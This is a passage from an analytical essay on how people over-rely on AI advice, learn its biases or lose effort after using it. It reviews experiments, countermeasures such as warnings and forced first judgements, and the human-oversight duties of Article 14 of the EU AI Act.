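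The study also can't show whether doctors missed some kinds of polyp more than others, because a detection rate falls when doctors miss adenomas, whatever the reason. To look for learned bias, researchers would need to know which kinds of polyp the software tends to overlook. If doctors later missed mainly those kinds, they would seem to have learned the software's bias, whereas a loss of skill or vigilance would be more likely if they missed more of every kind.

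Experience with AI may also improve later work. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a newer Norwegian trial, reports that evidence is still scarce on whether doctors improve or lose skill over time.

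A loss of effort can look like a loss of skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials in which people solved fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant, supplied with the solutions, for the first 11 or 12 problems. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and the group had three more problems to do alone. The control group never had the assistant. Everyone could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

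| Last three problems | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, after using the AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| First trial, never had the AI | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| Second trial, after using the AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second trial, never had the AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |

The first trial may have exaggerated the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by asking it for answers. In the second trial, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions its members had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The difference in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6 but remained significant.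 The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so people who give up easily may have been more likely to ask for answers.

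The problem here wasn't learned bias, because the AI had the correct solutions and so made no consistent mistake for people to learn. Participants probably didn't forget how to handle fractions in about ten minutes either. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems alone, and people get better at fractions with practice, so the AI group may only have missed that practice. The skipping looks more like reduced effort, though there was no penalty for it, and participants might skip less if there were.

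### An error in the wrong direction

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions, held two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. On the new items, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first.

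Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the same period, which was not significant. Some of the larger fall was therefore probably temporary. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue may explain it. The study had no group without AI, so people might have got worse after judging news items for this long even if they had never used the chatbot.

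Unlike the loss on the fraction problems, this one had a clear direction. Participants became much worse at recognising fake news but hardly changed on real news, so they were more inclined to call an item real. The chatbot had no such bias, because the researchers had already removed the six items it misclassified, and half of the items in each discussion were fake. A directional error can therefore show learned bias only if the advice was biased in the same direction.

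But even an accurate advisor can correct people mostly in one direction. If participants had started out too suspicious, the chatbot would mostly have corrected them towards "real", and they might then have answered "real" too often. Researchers could test this by comparing the corrections each person received with the errors that person made later.

### A missing tool or a changed person

When people do worse without an AI than with it, the difference shows how much the AI was helping, not that using it has changed them. A mathematics experiment that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025 illustrates this. High-school classes practised with an ordinary chatbot (GPT Base), a version designed to guide them (GPT Tutor), or no AI. All then took an exam without AI.

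| Difference from classes without AI, in points out of 100 | Practice, with the AI | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +13.7 | −5.4 |
| GPT Tutor | +36.1 | −0.4 |

The GPT Tutor students lost their 36-point advantage when the exam began and they no longer had the tutor. They did about as well in the exam as students who had never had it, so there was no sign that they had lost any ability.

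The chatbot seemed to have harmed the GPT Base students, who scored 5.4 points below the students without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues question the statistics behind this result. The data include 2,848 observations of students, but the experimenters assigned whole classrooms to each condition, and there were only 44 classrooms. Students in one classroom share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together, so the number of classrooms limits how precisely the effect can be estimated. Six of the 13 GPT Base classrooms had teachers with no class in another condition, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's.

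The original method of accounting for students sharing classrooms gives a p-value of about 0.02. Methods better suited to so few classrooms give about 0.11, with a confidence interval from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. Without an adjustment for teachers, the estimated loss shrinks to 2 points. GPT Base may have harmed the students, but this experiment is weak evidence that it did. The students took the exam minutes after practice, so it could not show whether any harm lasted.

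### Comparing two histories

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues proposed a general framework for such questions in October 2026. They call what a person carries forward from using AI a "residual human state". It can include competence, judgement, reliance on AI, motivation, bias and a sense of control, and these may change in different directions. People also change without AI, through practice, fatigue and forgetting, so the framework defines an after-effect as a difference between two histories at a stated delay:

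after-effect at delay *t* = (state at *t* after history A) − (state at *t* after history B).

History B can include AI use. For the fraction problems, it could be practice with an assistant that gives only hints. The same AI might therefore have a harmful after-effect compared with one alternative but not with another.

Their reanalysis of Corbett and Tangen's data shows why the comparison matters. Straight after the intervention, people who had the AI dialogue believed their strongest misconception 36.6 points less than the neutral group. Two months later the difference was 20.8 points. It would be natural to conclude that more than two-fifths of the effect had worn off. But belief in the AI dialogue group had risen by only 6.0 points, while belief in the neutral group had fallen by 9.8, although nobody had corrected it:

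reduction in the difference = 6.0 − (−9.8) = 15.8 points.

Part of the fall in the neutral group may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had selected each person's highest rating. The split also depends on what the people who dropped out believed, which is unknown. The AI dialogue's advantage over the textbook group fell only slightly, from 9.8 points to 8.2, because both groups had moved back by similar amounts.

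The framework also requires more than a non-significant result to support a claim that nothing has changed. To show that GPT Tutor preserved students' ability, researchers would have to decide how small a difference is negligible and then show that the true difference is smaller.

The framework can't identify the cause of an after-effect. For example, a single shift in criterion could look like a gain in competence alongside a new bias.

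### An experiment to separate the outcomes

None of these studies combines everything needed to tell the outcomes apart. The tissue experiments had control groups, new cases and errors with a known direction, but no delayed test. The dialogues on psychology misconceptions had a delayed test, but they were designed to correct beliefs, not to pass on a consistent error. Adding a delayed test to the tissue task could make it possible to distinguish the outcomes.

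Researchers would randomly assign people to five groups. The first would have no AI, and the second would have one that is always right. The third group's AI would call every 40/60 sample positive, and the fourth group's would have the opposite bias, calling every 60/40 sample negative. The fifth group's AI would make as many mistakes as the biased ones, but scattered in both directions. Everyone would judge some samples alone, then judge the main set with their group's AI, if it had one, and then judge samples alone again.

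The final test would mix old images with new ones. The old images would need a patient's name or some other memorable detail so that people could recognise them. Each image should be old for half the participants and new for the rest, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The group without AI would also see its old images in the main set, but without labels.

Suppose that people without AI call 10 per cent of the 40/60 samples positive, whether old or new, while people who used the AI with the "positive" bias call 30 per cent of the new samples and 42 per cent of the old ones positive. The extra 20 points on new samples suggest a general tendency to call samples positive. The further 12 points on old samples suggest that people also remember, or still believe, what the AI told them about particular patients.

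Comparison with the group whose AI had the opposite bias shows whether the 20 points reflect the direction of the AI's bias. Suppose people without AI also misclassify 10 per cent of the 60/40 samples. If both groups that used a biased AI misclassify 20 per cent of each type, they have become less accurate without favouring either answer. If one group misclassifies 30 per cent of the 40/60 samples but only 2 per cent of the 60/40 samples, and the other does the reverse, both can still tell the samples apart as well as people without AI, but their answers have shifted in opposite directions, in line with their AIs' biases.

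| What remains | Old images | New images | Comparison between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about particular patients | More of the AI's answers | No change | The two biased groups differ on old images only |
| Learned bias | Errors in the AI's direction | Errors in the AI's direction | The two biased groups err in opposite directions |
| Loss of skill | More errors of both kinds | More errors of both kinds | Appears even after an AI that is always right |
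| Loss of effort | More skipped or hurried answers | More skipped or hurried answers | Shrinks when correct answers earn more money |
| Nothing, apart from the missing tool | No change | No change | All groups perform like the group without AI |

"No change" means no difference from the group without AI. Several of these outcomes could occur together, and the researchers would still be able to estimate each one from the comparisons. To separate skill from effort, they would let participants skip samples, record how long they took, and raise the pay of some participants partway through the test.

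Half of each group would take the final test immediately and again four weeks later. The other half would take it only after four weeks, because an earlier test might affect the later result by giving people practice at checking for themselves or at repeating the AI's mistake. The group without AI would also have to come back, because its performance may change in the meantime.

After four weeks, most people will probably have forgotten the individual patients. Beliefs about those patients should have little effect, and people should make about as many errors on old images as on new ones. But people can apply a rule such as "slightly light samples are positive" without remembering any patient. If the two biased groups still made opposite errors on new samples, that would be strong evidence of a lasting learned bias.

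## Which countermeasures act on which effect

Most countermeasures against bad advice act while the advice is on the screen. Designers try to make people look more carefully or trust the machine less, and researchers count how often people still accept a wrong recommendation. A lower count suggests less automation bias, and perhaps less belief revision. It gives little indication of learned bias, where people repeat the machine's mistake in cases without advice.

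| Measure | How it should work | Effect it should mainly reduce | Tests without the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about errors | People keep checking | Automation bias | Three experiments |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | People have to examine the case | Automation bias | No direct test, but people who decided first still learned a bias |
| Explanations | People can judge the reasons | Belief revision after wrong advice | Tests of skill, not of learned bias |
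| Stated confidence | People give doubtful advice less weight | Belief revision after wrong advice | One, which found no benefit |
| Cheaper checking | Checking becomes worth the effort | Automation bias | No clear test |
| Feedback on each case | People find out which answers were wrong | Learned bias | One, with an ambiguous result |

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested messages that people read once, before starting the tissue task. As before, the AI always mislabelled one mixture, and the last 25 samples had no labels.

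The first experiment had 175 students. One group read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third got no figure. The researchers rounded these figures from a true error rate of 16.7 per cent. The second experiment, with 198 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI.

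| Experiment | Message | People | Errors on the mislabelled mixture, AI on | Errors on the same mixture, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
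| Third | General warning, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read the error rate did better than those who read the equivalent accuracy rate, both with the AI and without it, but not significantly. The only reliable difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase. Stating the error rate is probably the better choice, and it takes no extra effort, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

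The message seems to have worked by keeping people watchful. Students who were given no accuracy figure made more errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, while the other two groups made about as many in both halves. More accurate estimates of the AI's error rate can't explain the benefit, because the students without a figure had the most accurate estimates and still followed its wrong labels most often. They put the error rate at 22 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in the "20% wrong" group and 35 per cent in the "80% correct" group.

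The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment, whether the AI was on or off. In the third, it made hardly any difference while the AI was on, and the warned and unwarned groups both made far more errors than the control group, which worked without AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced learned bias, because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the control group after the AI was switched off.

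This argument is weaker than it looks. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. The difference between the warned group and the control group was significant before correction for multiple comparisons (*t* = 2.08, *p* about 0.04), but not after.

The three experiments are more convincing together. With the AI off, people who had read about its errors made fewer mistakes than people who had not, by 12, 14 and 9 points. The average reduction, with more weight on the more precise results, is about 12 points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 6 to 17). A sentence or two about the AI's errors at the start probably reduces learned bias but doesn't remove it.

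The results for evenly mixed samples are a reason to doubt that the warnings changed people's underlying bias. In the first two experiments, warned participants classified these samples in the direction of the AI's mistake slightly less often than unwarned participants, but the differences weren't significant (45 against 54 per cent, and 59 against 66). Looking carefully can correct an error on a 60/40 sample, but it can't settle how to classify a 50/50 one. Perhaps the warned participants were just as biased as the others but better at overriding the bias when the correct answer was clear.

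How long the protection lasts is also unknown, because the second experiment took about 14 minutes. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a much harder test, in which people judge new claims months later, without the assistant, on topics they have not practised.

### Deciding first

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. People had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or choose whether to see it at all. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best, according to the summary in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that a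 step has to cause enough friction to make people think, but that too much can overload them and worsen their work.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) found that three countermeasures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

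Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 employees of a large company answer eight questions on topics such as parental leave, using a reference document and an AI-drafted reply. Half of the drafts were false. On half of their tasks, participants had to write their own answer first, read the document first, or look at passages highlighted by the software. False drafts did about as much damage with these steps as without them. But there was little over-reliance to prevent, because participants used only 13 per cent of the false drafts, compared with 92 per cent of the accurate ones.

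Participants who sometimes had to write first used the AI's text 61 per cent of the time on tasks without that step, compared with 42 per cent in the highlighting group. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), but it suggests that people may compensate for forced effort by making less effort later. Some participants also pasted a false draft next to their own correct answer, a form of compliance that would not show up in a count of switched decisions.

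None of these studies tested people after the AI was gone. But the participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces always answered first and still learned the AI's bias, even though they had also practised alone.

People can learn from advice they reject. Suppose the clinician calls a 40/60 sample negative, sees the label "positive" and keeps her answer. She has not complied, and her weight of advice is zero. But she has seen one more mixed sample paired with "positive", and in the simple learning equation her tilt depends on the gap between her answers and the AI's, whether or not she follows the advice. After forty such samples she may say "positive" before the label appears. A researcher who counted only switches would record perfect independence until then, and would still see no switch afterwards because the clinician and the AI agree.

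Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice might even speed up learning of the AI's bias, since predicting and then seeing a different answer is much like a lesson with feedback. No experiment seems to have used the same biased AI to compare answering before seeing the advice with answering after.

### Explanations

An explanation may make the AI's advice easier to check, which should reduce automation bias, or it may help people decide how much to believe. It helps them decide only if it is more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong, but a fluent language model can write a good case for a right or a wrong answer.

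The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, others in which they increased it, and a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on the performance of people and AI together. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct explanations did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation.

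Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a larger benefit from a language model's explanations, which raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right but lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If the two figures are on the same scale, laypeople gain on average when the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time (21 ÷ 34). Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for bad advice, and resistance to such advice increased with clinical experience.

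In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices learned to diagnose cancer with an AI that gave only a nodule's location and the probability that it was malignant. They later did better on unaided cases than novices who had trained without AI, although the benefit was smaller than in an earlier study where the AI also described diagnostic features. Explanations may therefore help, but people can learn a good deal from labelled examples alone. Such learning is useful when the labels are right, but it is also how participants in the tissue task could have learned the wrong rule.

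*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's answer with the one a person probably has in mind. Whether participants saw the explanation at once or only after making a decision made little difference to how well they learned or how often they over-relied on the AI. Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, followed 250 people through two studies with problem-solving games. People tended to do better alone later if their assistant had explained the state of the problem, and worse if it had supplied the next move. These are correlations, and people who ask for the next move may already be struggling.

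These studies tested for skill, so they can't show how explanations affect learned bias. An explanation such as "positive, because 40 per cent of the cells are dark" might expose the AI's mistake to anyone who remembered the correct rule. But people might also learn the wrong rule faster from it than from a label alone.

### Stated confidence

An AI's overall accuracy hides how much less accurate it is on hard cases than on easy ones. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time overall, but 95 per cent of the time when it reports high confidence and 65 per cent when it reports low confidence. A clinician who puts the chance of disease at 30 per cent, and whose evidence doesn't overlap with the AI's, should raise it to 89 per cent after a high-confidence "positive" but only to 44 per cent after a low-confidence one. Without the confidence rating, she would raise it to 63 per cent in both cases.

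This helps only if the AI is less confident where it is more often wrong. That may not hold for a consistent bias, because a system that calls every 40/60 sample positive could do so with high confidence. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend adding a forced step only when the AI is not highly confident, which would save effort but skip the step when the AI is confidently wrong.

Cabitza and Vicente did test unaided judgements, and seeing the AI's confidence had brought their students no clear benefit.

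### Cheaper checking

*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task independently. A filled-in sudoku takes much less time to check than an empty one takes to solve, but checking advice on a faint shadow in a mammogram saves no such effort, because the reader has to search the image either way. This difference may explain much of the disagreement about whether explanations reduce over-reliance.

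In the checking model, checking an AI that makes half as many errors is still worthwhile if each check takes half the effort. Making checks easier gives people less reason to stop checking after a long run of correct advice, whereas warnings leave the effort of each check unchanged.

Tools that help people check AI output still have to be well designed. *AI Watchdog* describes a data-analysis tool that split its work into editable steps and assumptions, which made it easier for users to verify and correct. Ashktorab and colleagues tested highlighting for the same purpose, but one user complained that it hardly ever marked the part of the document with the answer. Poor highlighting may be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to skip the rest of the document.

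It is unclear whether checks that take little effort also reduce learned bias. They would show clinicians more often that the cells contradict the label, which should slow the learning, but researchers don't seem to have tested clinicians afterwards.

### Feedback on each case

Feedback is the only one of these measures that gives people the correct answer. It could act on all three effects, since the clinician would discover that she had stopped checking, that she had trusted the AI too much, or that the AI was wrong about one particular mixture.

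The learning equation gives a rough estimate of how feedback would affect a learned tilt. If feedback tripled the pull of a person's own evidence, the tilt in the earlier example would level off at 2.5 points instead of 6.25. Some tilt would remain because the person would still be learning from the advice.

Direct evidence is scarce. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, the feedback in Cabitza and Vicente's experiment may only have made students more willing to say "positive". The hidden sign was also correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether feedback protects people from learning a wrong sign.

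Feedback in ordinary work is slow and selective. If the AI and the reader both clear a mammogram, a missed cancer may appear years later at another hospital. Readers therefore get the least feedback on omission errors. A clinic could provide some of the missing feedback by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the reader's workload and revealing the answer right after each decision.

### Losing the good advice

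A countermeasure can easily stop people from following wrong advice if it stops them from following any advice. The tired clinician would get 45 of the 60 samples right alone and 50 by copying every label. If a frightening warning made her ignore the AI, she would accept none of its ten mistakes, but she would get five fewer samples right than by copying. If she ignored it on a random half of the samples and copied the rest, she would average 47.5 correct. She would do much better by rejecting only the labels on the ten 40/60 samples, which the AI gets wrong. Even if she got just six of those right herself, her total would be 56.

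A general warning mostly shifts people's criterion, so they demand more evidence before they accept any label. Information about where the AI fails improves their sensitivity by helping them tell its good labels from its bad ones.

Vicente and Matute's warnings had no obvious downside of this kind. In the first experiment, the three groups did equally well on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. But anyone could confirm a correct label by looking at the cells, which isn't possible in many real tasks. The third experiment shows that people could have lost accuracy by ignoring correct advice. The group without AI misclassified 13 per cent of the 40/60 samples, which the AI in that experiment labelled correctly, while the groups with AI misclassified 3 to 5 per cent. Vicente and Matute also cite a study by Gaba and colleagues, in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust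 a fair model.

To detect this loss, researchers need to count how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice. Paying people for accuracy avoids part of the problem because it rewards them for using good advice as well as for resisting bad advice. In the film experiments, though, it made people only somewhat less reliant on the AI.

### What Article 14 requires

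European law relies on a human overseer and names one of the three effects. Article 14 of the Artificial Intelligence Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and in many medical devices. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
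- remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

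None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure their staff's understanding of AI, and now must take measures to support it.

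The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out that month, and the others were still in development.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias most resembles the general warning in the tissue task. In the third experiment, that warning had almost no effect on errors while the AI was on, which is when automation bias occurs. Any benefit came after the AI was turned off, against a learned bias that Article 14 doesn't mention. One experiment can't show that awareness is useless, and the second experiment was more favourable, but a provider could satisfy the wording with a notice that changes very little. The duty to explain a system's limitations looks more promising, because the explanation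 could cover the kinds of case on which the system tends to fail.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the burden on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital can make the provider's instructions ineffective by giving a reader five seconds per image. The paper also argues that the Act's awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

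### An overseer who has learned from the machine

There is still a good case for human oversight. A person may know things about a patient that the AI doesn't, can notice that a case is unlike anything the system was built for, and can switch the system off. People also catch many errors even under poor conditions. In the third experiment, the unwarned participants, whose judgement the AI had clearly affected, still gave the right answer on 65 per cent of the samples the AI got wrong.

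But people often expect oversight to do more than this. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research institute complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and assume they can stop worrying about an AI once a human looks over its output.

Learned bias raises a further objection to human oversight, which Vicente and Matute also make. Overseers are useful because their mistakes differ from the AI's, but working with the AI can make their mistakes more like its own. Suppose a hospital sensibly has its overseers judge each sample before they see the AI's label. Going by the third experiment, people who had never used the AI would misjudge about 6 per cent of the samples it mislabels, while people who had worked with it without a warning would misjudge about 24 per cent. When they then saw the label, it would agree with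 their mistaken judgement.

A second overseer may not help much. If two people each miss 24 per cent of these errors independently, about 6 per cent get past both. If they have learned the same mistake from the same AI and miss the same samples, the figure stays at 24 per cent. *Tool and Trainer?* warns that training with AI could make individuals more accurate while making their errors more alike, which would lower the value of a second opinion. The rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification requires them to check separately, but they could still share a bias.

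The usual statistics could also mislead a manager. If overseers override the AI less often each year, the AI may be improving, or the overseers may be coming to agree with its mistakes. If the hospital evaluates the AI against the overseers' judgements, its measured accuracy will rise in both cases.

An overseer who misses a quarter of the AI's characteristic errors is still much better than no overseer. Barring everyone who has used the AI would be unwise, because people also learn from its good advice. A hospital could instead periodically test its overseers on unlabelled cases with known answers and compare them with colleagues who have never used the AI. If the regular users erred more often in the same direction as the AI, the hospital would know which kinds of case to send to someone else.
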